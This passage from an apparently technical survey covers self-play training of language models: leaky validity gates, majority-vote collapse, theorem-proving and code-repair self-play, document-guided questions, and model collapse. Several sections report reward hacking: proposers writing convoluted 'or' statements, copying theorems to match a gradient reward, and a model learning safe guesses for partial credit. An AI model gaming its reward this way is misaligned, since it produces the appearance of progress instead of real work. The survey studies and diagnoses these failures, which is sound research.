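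A mixed validation score, which also covers easier problems and other kinds of task, fell below its starting value only at a higher leak rate, 70%. At a leak rate of 40%, it ended at 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% measured before training. Under a strict gate it reached 61.9%, so a comparison with that run would have shown the damage at a 40% leak rate.

Pu and colleagues contrast these thresholds with a theoretical result about noisy checkers and fixed sets of tasks, in which learning reverses only when a checker accepts wrong items more often than right ones. The leaky gate at 40% still accepted every valid program and fewer than half of the invalid ones. The researchers attribute the collapse at a lower error rate than the theory predicts to feedback, since bad tasks in the pool also change what the proposer writes next. But the two thresholds are not directly comparable, because the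 theory is about mistakes in scoring answers and these mistakes were in admitting tasks.

The thresholds are also rough. No run had a leak rate between 20% and 40%, and the paper gives one result per setting, with no repeated seeds or error bars. The only random seed it lists controls which bad programs leak through.

In one run, the researchers trained a model under a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Its accuracy kept pace with the fully strict run until step 400, but was 42.0% against 67.4% at step 450 and 48.1% against 68.6% at step 500. They conclude that relaxing the gate does not help even after training has stabilised. Yet a run with a 5% leak from the start ended at 66.8%. Either a late leak does more harm than a constant one, or similar runs can differ by around 20 points. If similar runs differ that much, the 4-point advantage of grounded rewards in the gated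 Python runs is weak evidence that they help.

### How far the gate outranks the reward

On Python, the difference between gated and ungated runs is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The broader claim, that no reward is sufficient without a gate, depends on the environment, since a grounded reward prevented collapse by itself in the small language. Pu and colleagues reply that the interpreter acts as an implicit gate there because it guarantees unambiguous outputs. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then becomes that a grounded solver needs a pool of tasks with definite answers, which either a filter or the environment can supply.

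The gate also depends on the same interpreter that could score the answers. To check that a program gives the same output twice, Python has to run it, and the output is the correct answer. Anyone who can run this gate on these tasks can therefore use a grounded reward with almost no extra computation. Filtering without scoring would be more useful where a program can check that a question is valid but cannot answer it. R-Zero's mathematics questions have neither kind of check, so the stable runs here do not show that votes on such questions are safe.

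*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) compared filtering and scoring on particular mistakes, also using Qwen3-4B-Base and Python output prediction. Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the model usually answered 55. The table shows how often the model made this kind of mistake after three rounds of training on its own tasks, in two runs with different seeds.

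| Answer key used in training | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61% | 62% |
| The model's stated output, unchecked | 67% | 42% |
| The model's stated output, kept only if Python agreed | 16% | 19% |
| Python's output | 4% | 4% |

Filtering removed most of the mistakes, and scoring with Python's outputs removed nearly all of them. This filter was stricter than Pu and colleagues' gate, which admits a valid program even if the proposer states the wrong output. On a second mistake, about dividing negative numbers, filtering did better with one seed and scoring did better with the other. Elsewhere in the study, the same training setup corrected a planted misunderstanding in 58% of samples with one seed and 28% with the other, another reason for caution about single runs.

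Other work also supports filtering tasks, but suggests that the reward matters too. In *SCOPE* (2026), a proposer writes open-ended tasks from documents, and a frozen copy of the starting model filters them. Without the filter, the proposer began producing generic tasks unrelated to the document. The frozen copy also scored the answers and tended to give long ones higher scores, so the solver's responses kept growing until the researchers added a length control.

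*PhysEvolve* (2026) reports a clearer reward failure in self-play on physics problems from a simulator. The reward gave partial credit for answers close to the true value. On one type of problem, the average reward was 0.373 although no answer in 100 rounds was exactly right. On two other types, rewards averaged 0.664 and 0.787 with exact accuracy below 7%. The model had learned safe guesses, such as an initial velocity of zero or the middle of the allowed range. Pu and colleagues tested only two kinds of solver reward, and neither gave credit for near misses.

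### Why gated agreement training stayed stable

Valid tasks alone cannot explain why Pu and colleagues' runs stayed stable, because majority-vote training in other studies eventually collapsed on human-written problems with definite answers. The table compares Pu and colleagues' runs with one by He and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B and one by Shafayat and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The He and Shafayat runs both used the DAPO mathematics problems.

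| | Gated self-play | Votes, Qwen3-1.7B | Votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver problems per step | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.01 | None | 0.001 |
| Decline | None by step 700 | Collapse within 220 steps | After 400–600 steps |
| Problems attempted by then | 5,600 | About 14,000 | 6,400–9,600 |

The last row multiplies steps by problems per step, so a repeated problem is counted each time. By this measure, the gated runs ended before the point where either of the others declined. The gate still made a difference, because the ungated runs with an intrinsic solver collapsed after about 1,600 problems. But the experiment does not show that a gated run would last ten times as long.

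The stronger KL penalty probably helped only a little. When He and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, collapse came about 40 steps later. The model and subject may matter more. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority-vote training stayed stable over long runs only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, while the other models tested failed. Predicting what a short program prints may also produce fewer shared mistakes than competition mathematics does.

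Pu and colleagues' intrinsic reward, the agreement share, is gentler than a majority vote because the answer with the second-most support still earns something. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed both rewards in a mathematical model of a single problem with ten possible answers. They calculated that a term that spreads out the answers needs a strength of 0.766 to undo a collapse under a majority vote, and 0.243 under an agreement share. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies these figures by 2.07 and 6.55, which brings both to about 1.59. Pu and colleagues used that division, so the gentler reward is unlikely to explain much.

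A small supply of new tasks is a more promising explanation, since He and colleagues' vote-based runs collapsed on large sets of problems but not on small ones. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this difference to how often training returns to each problem. With more problems, it returns to each one less often, so each answer settles more slowly. But a habit that affects every problem, such as favoring a particular number, is rewarded on all of them and grows at the same rate however many there are. The answers therefore settle before the habit takes over when there are few problems, but not when there are many. In a small Transformer, removing the part of the network that could carry such a shared habit prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

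The gated runs may have behaved like training on a small set of tasks. Late in the strict run with intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. The proposer wrote 128 programs per step, so the pool gained about one new task per step, and the solver mostly practised on old ones.

### The learning ceiling

The same shortage limited what the stable runs could learn. In the gated run with both rewards grounded, accuracy rose quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, while the solver practised on stored problems, and then stopped improving.

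Loosening the gate did not raise this ceiling. At leak rates up to 20%, the share of proposals that entered the pool stayed flat, and the strict gate gave the best scores. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to a second filter, which requires tasks to be at the right difficulty for the solver, rather than to the validity check. The experiment did not vary this second filter separately.

Chauhan and colleagues show how a difficulty filter can block learning even when the answer key is right. They fine-tuned a model to count from zero when a question asks for "the k-th smallest" number in a list. In the first round of self-play, the key was correct for 395 of 428 tasks of this kind. The filter kept only tasks the solver got right in one to seven of eight attempts. The solver almost never answered the k-th smallest tasks correctly, so only one of them passed. After six rounds, the model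 still made the mistake in 96% of samples.

The runs by Pu and colleagues were therefore stable partly because the model had little new material left to learn from. No one yet knows whether agreement rewards would remain safe with a steady supply of new tasks. The researchers suggest planning the curriculum better or occasionally adding problems from outside the loop.

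## 2025 to 2026: target problems, real bugs and documents as guides for the questions

In Pu and colleagues' experiments, Python could check whether a program always gave the same output but, like any verifier, could not check whether the question was worth asking. Rewarding difficulty does not solve this problem, because a question can be both hard and useless.

Several teams therefore guided the proposer with material from outside the loop, such as unsolved problems, real bugs, documents or worked solutions. This brings human material back into self-play, so a comparison can show how much the self-play itself contributes only if the other methods get the same material.

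### Theorem proving before guided self-play

Formal theorem proving is the clearest case because a compiler can check the answers. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, the compiler rejects a proof if any step fails. A false statement has no proof, so it cannot add a wrong answer to the training data. If self-play still goes wrong, the cause must be the choice of statements or the training algorithm.

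At first, people supplied the statements to prove. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) used expert iteration, as the Hex program had, but with proofs instead of moves. With the same amount of computation, expert iteration did far better than proof search without training. When the statements varied enough in difficulty, the model proved progressively harder ones without being given their proofs.

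Such a curriculum stops when the remaining statements are all too hard, because the model then finds no new proofs to learn from. Dong and Ma (2025) addressed this in *STP* with the Self-play Theorem Prover, in which one model both writes new statements and tries to prove them. They took the idea from mathematicians, who often make progress by posing variants of known results. The proposer, which this literature calls the conjecturer, starts from a statement the solver has proved and earns a reward for writing a new one that the solver can barely prove.

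STP's proposer tended to write artificially complicated statements, even though Lean checked every proof. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that STP needed hand-made filters to remove them. STP also expands from what the solver can already prove, which may not lead towards any particular unsolved problem.

When AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, faces a hard problem, it trains on variants of that problem before trying the original again. A language model from Google's Gemini family writes the variants. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that the Gemini model stays fixed, so the variants do not adapt to what AlphaProof has learned.

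### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues combined a target with a proposer that learns. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts from three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing Lean proofs. The copies act as solver, proposer and guide. The targets were 3,323 Lean statements, mostly automatic translations of human-written problems from grade-school to undergraduate level. Each round works as follows:

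1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one related but simpler statement.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for statements that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the guide's score.

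Like the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward, the difficulty score is 1 − s for a success rate of s, and zero if the solver never succeeds. It is also zero for the easiest 30% of each batch. The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0.

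Suppose the proposer writes a clean lemma that would directly help with the target, so its relevance is 4. The guide gives it 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 out of 8. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 before rescaling. An equally relevant statement whose conclusion joins several unrelated claims with "or" earns nothing. The formula penalizes irrelevance less, since a clean statement unrelated to the target, with a relevance of 1, still gets 4.

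The researchers removed the guide to see what it prevented. After about 4 million model outputs, the unguided proposer began writing many more statements that the solver could prove, but these statements did not help with the targets. More than 80% of its conclusions contained an "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets', and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The proposer was probably exploiting the difficulty score. To prove "A or B or C", the solver needs to prove only one part, but having to discover which one can make the statement hard without making it instructive.

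### Projected limits and a much larger model

To compare long training runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets that each method had proved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the number of model outputs so far, R₀ is the initial share, and A is the share the curve approaches in the long run. The curve is halfway between R₀ and A when C equals C_mid, and B sets how steeply it rises.

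SGS had a projected limit of 67.1%. The strongest baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, had a projected limit about 7 percentage points lower, which SGS passed in fewer than 80 rounds. Both methods worked on the same targets, so the gap does not come from access to different problems. The baseline left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million outputs, and SGS proved almost 10% of those within 8 million. SGS used twice as many outputs, but the baseline was already within about a percentage point of its projected limit.

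The guide accounts for little of this gain. Without it, the projected limit fell to 65.5%, and the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1 points when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. SGS still stayed ahead of the unguided version throughout the run. Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more, since a proposer with neither targets nor a guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

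A fixed proposer, as in AlphaProof, beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than an unguided proposer that could learn. The solver soon mastered the kinds of statement the fixed proposer wrote and ran short of useful practice. SGS also overtook STP on the same targets after about a million outputs.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did at pass@4. But a target counted for SGS if its solver proved it at any point in training, so the solver had made about 1,600 attempts at the hardest targets, while the larger model had four attempts at each. The smaller model had also trained on these problems. Its proofs are valid, since Lean checked them, but the comparison does not show which model would do better on new theorems.

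The guide also reflects some human judgement. The researchers watched a long trial run, noted flaws in the proposer's statements, and instructed the guide to give statements with those flaws lower scores. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would answer in the right format. The guide does not learn during SGS, and the researchers expect that harder targets would need one that does.

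Even with a good guide, self-play can stop helping if the solver's outputs lose their variety. When the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that compares rollouts within a group as GRPO does, the solver came to prove each statement either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. SGS then had essentially the same projected limit as CISPO without self-play.

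### A theory of growing knowledge

Chen and Li ask when this kind of self-play could keep expanding what a solver can prove. They treat theorems as points in an infinite graph, where an edge joins two theorems if every solver in a given class has nearly the same chance of proving either one. The proposer moves at random along the edges, and the solver trains on the theorems the proposer reaches.

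Their main condition is that no finite group of theorems is nearly cut off from the rest. If the proposer chooses evenly among neighbouring theorems, every finite group A must satisfy

edges leaving A ≥ (total number of edge-ends in A) ÷ κ,

where κ is a fixed constant. In a branching tree whose points each have three neighbours, a connected group of n points has n + 2 edges leaving it, so the number of ways out grows with the group. Along a straight chain, a connected group has only two edges leaving it, however large it is, and the condition fails.

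If the condition holds and the solver generalises well enough from its training examples, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because each round can add a fixed fraction of what the solver already knows. Pu and colleagues' gated runs reached a learning ceiling instead. Real solvers may generalise less well than the theory assumes, or real proposers may not reach the graph's connections.

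An increase in the number of theorems a solver can prove can also be worthless, since the new ones could all be variations of one arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore count the theorems within a few steps of those that the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but one solver's six come from a single cluster and the other's come from two, the second solver has more new theorems within a few steps.

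Their improved proposer favours neighbouring theorems from which random walks spread out most widely. Calculating this spread directly would require the whole graph, so they propose training a model to represent each theorem as a list of numbers, such that comparing two lists shows how much the theorems' random walks overlap. This proposer encourages breadth in every direction, whereas SGS searches for stepping stones to particular targets.

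### Bugs that resemble real mistakes

In code repair, tests can confirm that a program is broken and that a repair works, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct both to put bugs into correct programs and to fix them. A bug is valid if the program still runs but fails at least one test. The proposer's reward is 1 if one, two or three of the solver's four repairs succeed, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug is invalid.

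The researchers built a benchmark, BugSourceBench, to check whether practice on these bugs helps with others. It has 127 test tasks, each with four broken programs. One is a correct solution in which people planted a mistake, and another is a language model's faulty attempt that people edited. The other two are unedited failures by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. All four programs share the same task and tests, so only the origin of the bug changes. The "human" bugs are imitations, since annotators planted them, although they had instructions to make realistic mistakes.

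Under plain self-play, the fix rate rose at first and later fell, with the largest drops on the two sets that people had worked on. Meanwhile, the model kept getting better at fixing its own bugs. Using separate weights for the proposer and the solver did not prevent the decline.

Anchored Self-Play adds 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources but from different tasks. A separate model measures how closely each of the proposer's edits resembles the five nearest reference edits, and the proposer gets a bonus when an edit scores above the average of its recent ones. The solver also practises on some of the reference bugs. The table gives the share of test bugs that each model fixed in one attempt.

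| Training | Human | Human-edited | Qwen | gpt-oss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Solver only, with reference bugs | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Plain self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Anchored Self-Play's average score was 7.0 points higher than plain self-play's, mostly because it did better on bugs made by language models. On bugs made by people, the gain was 1.3 points, or about two programs. The table may understate the drift, because the researchers used a validation set to choose which saved version of a model to test. In another comparison, plain self-play scored 31.7% on the human bugs and Anchored Self-Play scored 64.2%. The 31.7% may come from a later point in training.

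Plain self-play did not use the reference bugs, but other runs control for that difference. The solver-only run in the table practised on the same reference bugs. Ordinary fine-tuning on bugs from the four sources averaged about 21%, below the untrained model. Adding the reference bugs to the solver's practice without the similarity bonus gave 29.5%, and using the bonus without the added practice gave 30.9%, so most of the improvement needed both.

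The benchmark still favours the method, since its test bugs come from the same four sources as the reference bugs. On DebugBench, a separate collection of bugs in programming exercises, Anchored Self-Play scored 60.3%, against 58.7% for plain self-play. When the researchers trained on DebugBench instead, the anchored model reached 66.3% on the held-out DebugBench bugs, while plain self-play stayed at 58.7%. The choice of references also affects which bugs the model learns to fix. With only human bugs as references, it fixed 67.5% of the human test bugs but only about 11% of each set of model-made bugs.

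Self-play SWE-RL, which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the proposer closer to real software by having it break and repair whole code repositories. This method uses much more human material, since every repository contains code that people wrote for actual use. Choi and colleagues did not test it, but they did try restricting the proposer to a set of small changes to a program's structure. The average fix rate fell to about 23%, so making bugs more orderly does not necessarily make them more useful.

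GASP, a 2026 method for coding models by Swadesh Jana and colleagues, gives the proposer hard real problems as "goalposts". Like SGS, it directs practice towards problems that matter outside the self-play loop. Bailey and colleagues list it among the methods that reward the proposer only according to the solver's success rate, so it has no equivalent of their guide. The goalposts are human material that the Absolute Zero Reasoner doesn't have, so comparing only those two methods would not separate the benefit of having the problems from the benefit of using them to guide the proposer.

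### Documents hidden from the solver

Documents can guide questions in subjects that have no proof checker or tests. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a question about a document and takes the answer from the text, and the solver then has to answer the question without seeing the document. One of the researchers, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, had earlier introduced asymmetric self-play.

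Unlike R-Zero's answers, these come from a text instead of a vote. The proposer again earns most when half of the solver's attempts, here eight, match the answer:

reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02), with v = p(1 − p),

where p is the share of attempts that match. The reward is 1 at p = 1/2, about 0.37 at p = 1/8, and 0.04 when all or none of the attempts match. A question in the wrong format costs 0.1.

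One document in the paper gives the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer used it to write a question about the diameter of the Moon. Later it used the same document to write a question about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses. The question gave the size and distance of the planet's moon, and the solver could work out the distance to the planet's star from the proportions. The answer was the document's figure for the distance to the Sun, so this question was harder than the first but its answer was still in the text.

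The program checks only that a question has the right format, not that its answer is correct. The document makes the proposer less likely to invent facts, but the proposer can still misread it or write an ambiguous question, and then the wrong answer becomes the answer key.

The table gives average scores on eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. Liu and colleagues reran the earlier methods. In the "Larger proposer" column, a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions.

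| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE used 20,000 documents from two collections, one of mathematical web pages and one suited to general reasoning. R-Zero and Absolute Zero used no documents, so comparing SPICE with them does not control for the added text. In a separate experiment that does, the 4B Qwen model scored 43.9 after training with documents and 40.7 after the same training without them, so more than half of the gain over the untrained model did not depend on documents.

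The difficulty reward mattered about as much, because a proposer with a rich source of questions can still choose poor ones. With the documents in place, switching from SPICE's reward to Absolute Zero's lowered the 4B model's score from 44.9 to 40.7, while R-Zero's reward gave 43.6.

The documents also determined what the model got better at. Training on only the mathematical pages gave averages of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while training on only the general documents gave 44.4 and 37.0. Training on both gave the best overall score but not the best score in either subject.

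### A few human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents R-Few, which keeps R-Zero's proposer and solver but adds some human data. R-Few uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 question-and-answer pairs from the web, or about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The proposer's prompt includes zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. With zero examples, the proposer writes questions as freely as it does in R-Zero.

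The solver trains on questions of medium difficulty from both the human examples and the new questions. A majority vote still determines the answers to the new questions. The human examples influence the questions the proposer generates and give the solver some better answers to train on, but they do not correct wrong votes.

They also kept the questions from getting longer. Under R-Zero, a measure of variety that counts distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later rose again, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct pairs. Yu and colleagues conclude that the proposer had learned to make its questions look difficult and varied by making them wordy. SGS's unguided proposer had also drifted towards long statements, even though Lean checked every proof. Under R-Few, the questions became harder while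 their length and variety stayed steady.

On nine benchmarks, R-Few with 5% of the data raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.9 to 56.7, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. General-Reasoner, trained on all of WebInstruct, scored 56.0. With the 4B model, R-Few reached 50.7 and General-Reasoner 54.3, so the small set of examples matched the full dataset only with the 8B model.

R-Zero has no human examples, and the main results include no model trained on the same 5% without self-play. A smaller experiment partly fills this gap, and suggests that the examples helped most when the proposer was also learning. With the human examples but without training the proposer, the 8B model averaged 68.0 in mathematics and 37.4 in general reasoning. R-Zero's averages work out at 67.6 and 36.3, and full R-Few's at 71.0 and 38.9.

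### Rewarding questions for the direction of the update

All these guides judge a question by its subject or style. *CompassPlay* (2026) judges it by what training on it would do to the solver. The solver's loss on a solution is lower when the model finds that solution more probable. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise it fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If a new question has gradient g and a set of reference solutions has gradient g_ref, one small training step of size η on the question lowers the reference loss by about

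η · (g · g_ref).

A question is useful by this measure if its gradient points the same way as the reference gradient. The dot product g · g_ref also grows with the length of g, so a question could score well just by having a large gradient. CompassPlay therefore divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 1). Questions with gradients (2, 2) and (5, −1) both have a dot product of 4, but their cosines are 1 and 0.55, because only the first gradient points in exactly the same direction as the reference.

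In its coding experiment, *CompassPlay* kept the Absolute Zero Reasoner's tasks but replaced its difficulty reward. The reference was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The proposer never saw them, and the solver trained only on programming tasks. The table averages three runs for each of the two learned proposers, but the version with an untrained proposer was run only once.

| Training | Programming | Mathematics |
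|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The 1.5-point gain in programming is large compared with the variation between runs. The 2.7-point gain in mathematics is less certain, because CompassPlay's runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The difficulty reward did not beat solver-only training in mathematics.

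CompassPlay used only 32 human solutions, but the Absolute Zero runs did not have them, and no run tested simply training on them. CompassPlay also took more computing time, 95 GPU-hours per run against 71 for Absolute Zero. After about 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics.

Another way to measure a question's value is to train on it. SOAR, an earlier method, trains a copy of the solver on each group of new problems and rewards the proposer if the copy improves on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s version of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours and left the model worse than it started. This result is weak evidence against SOAR, because the reimplementation differed from the original in five ways and was run only once.

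*CompassPlay* also tested gradient alignment in Lean, on the same 3,323 targets that SGS used. This test needed no human solutions, because the proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. The proposer soon learned to repeat the theorem, which was the surest way to match the reference gradient. By round 75, 96% of the statements eligible for the reward were near-copies. In an earlier round, 77.5% were exact copies apart from the names. The proposer in SGS has much less incentive to copy, because it is given theorems that the solver has not yet proved.

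CompassPlay multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the new statement's wording differed from the original, which brought the share of near-copies below 0.5%. With this change, CompassPlay needed 93 rounds to prove as many targets as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, and it used 40% fewer GPU-hours. The saving looks large partly because progress was slow in the later rounds. After 150 rounds, CompassPlay had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for training with the difficulty reward. Each method was run only once.

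## Archives of past tasks, solutions and versions

*CompassPlay* could discourage copying because its program compared each new statement with the theorem in the proposer's prompt. That comparison would miss a repeat of a statement the proposer wrote twenty rounds earlier, as would any reward computed only from the current batch. Recognising an old problem requires an archive, a stored collection of past problems, solutions or model versions. An archive can also keep material that the current model no longer produces and supply starting points for new attempts.

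An archive can contain incorrect entries. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's buffers accepted only programs that gave the same output twice, but other archives accept anything that wins enough votes or scores well on a benchmark, and some accept everything.

### Training on generated text, round after round

The simplest archive is the original training data. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that without it, when each generation of a model trains on unfiltered text from the previous one, the outputs can shift away from the original data and lose variety. Researchers call this model collapse. Unlike the collapse of majority-vote training, it involves no reward to exploit and comes from copying errors that build up.

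Rare material is the most likely to be lost. A kind of sentence that makes up 1% of a text has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 sentences. If the next model learns only from that sample, it has no examples of that kind to learn from.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the damage depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated since, the error stays bounded. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the "model" is a single number, an estimate of an average, and each new dataset adds a random error with variance v. If each dataset replaces the last, the errors add up, and after k generations the variance is k·v. If the datasets accumulate, the newest counts for only 1/k of the total, so it adds v/k². The variance is then

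v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds 1.65v. After ten generations it is 1.55v, against 10v with replacement. Accumulation keeps the estimate from wandering, but it can't make the estimate better than the first one, because the generated data contains no new information.

Both results left open whether strong language models behave the same way, because much of the evidence for collapse came from small models and much of the evidence for self-improvement came from large models with carefully designed training data. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately simple procedure on two capable open models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens of text, starting from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real passage, and then trained on that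 text.

After three rounds, the 7B model's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13B model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both models also got worse at predicting their original training data, apart from a brief improvement in the first round of one 13B run. By contrast, training on a billion tokens of curated real text raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3, so the training settings did not cause the declines.

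Nakamura and colleagues also tried keeping only the texts that the model itself found more or less predictable. None of these filters raised the average above its starting value, which fits the idea that a model's own opinion gives it no new information. Loss of variety does not obviously explain the decline. The average similarity between generated texts showed no consistent relationship with benchmark scores, while GPT-4o preferred real text to the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. The similarity result is weak evidence against Shumailov and colleagues' explanation, because an average can miss the loss of rare material.

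The researchers conclude that when self-training succeeds, its gains come from "external intelligence" that people built into the pipeline. Their experiments show that the plain procedure fails, but they did not test a pipeline that succeeds. They also replaced the generated text each round, so they did not test what happens when it accumulates.

### Convergence on what the verifier knows

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when something external does filter the data. A model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted ones. They analysed this loop for linear regression, in which the model is a list of coefficients θ that predicts y from x. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts an item if

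|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. The model never sees θ_c, only the verdicts. Even so, Yi and colleagues prove that it converges on θ_c if the number of accepted items grows without limit. Apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the expected distance to θ_c by at least a constant factor. A stricter verifier speeds this up without changing where it ends.

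Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, the model's first estimate is 6, and each round halves its distance to the verifier's estimate. The model's next four estimates are 8.5, 9.75, 10.38 and 10.69. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in the first two rounds, so someone who checked only those rounds would conclude that the loop worked, but the error then rises towards 1.

The researchers saw the early part of this curve in real models. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a separate verifier network rated most realistic. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best filtered model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without the filter made the images much worse. With verifiers trained on fewer real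 images, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse.

In a second experiment, a small language model trained on the 12.5% of its own news summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds, while training on unfiltered summaries barely changed them. The references were written for the training articles, so this verifier came close to checking the summaries against an answer key.

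The theorem covers linear models, and its assumptions don't hold exactly for a reasoning model, but it does clarify how stored data affects training. In Yi and colleagues' loop, the original data only sets the starting point, and its influence fades with each round. Including some of it in every training set would keep the model closer to what people wrote. This would help where the verifier is wrong, but it would hold the model back where the verifier is more accurate than that data.

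### Memories of past questions

In self-play, a proposer's questions can become less varied without its current reward reflecting the change. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch but has no record of earlier rounds. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that this penalty kept falling during training, which suggested growing variety, even though the questions increasingly repeated those from earlier rounds.

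They also found repetition that comparing the wording misses. In three generated questions, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, and only the phrasing differed slightly. In another three, the task was to find the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers. Only the given numbers changed, so the same method solves all three.

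R-Diverse compares questions by their solution methods. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function, with generic variable names and the question's numbers moved out of the main body. A second model turns the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar functions. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits therefore gets nearly the same embedding as one about cars and motorcycles.

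The method stores these embeddings and penalises new questions that resemble them:

penalty = 0.5 · max(0, s_max − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, s_mean − 0.25).

Here s_max is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question, and s_mean is its average similarity to all of them. If these are 0.9 and 0.45, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The difficulty reward cannot exceed 0.5, so this penalty removes more than half of it. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages questions in areas the proposer has already covered heavily.

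The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

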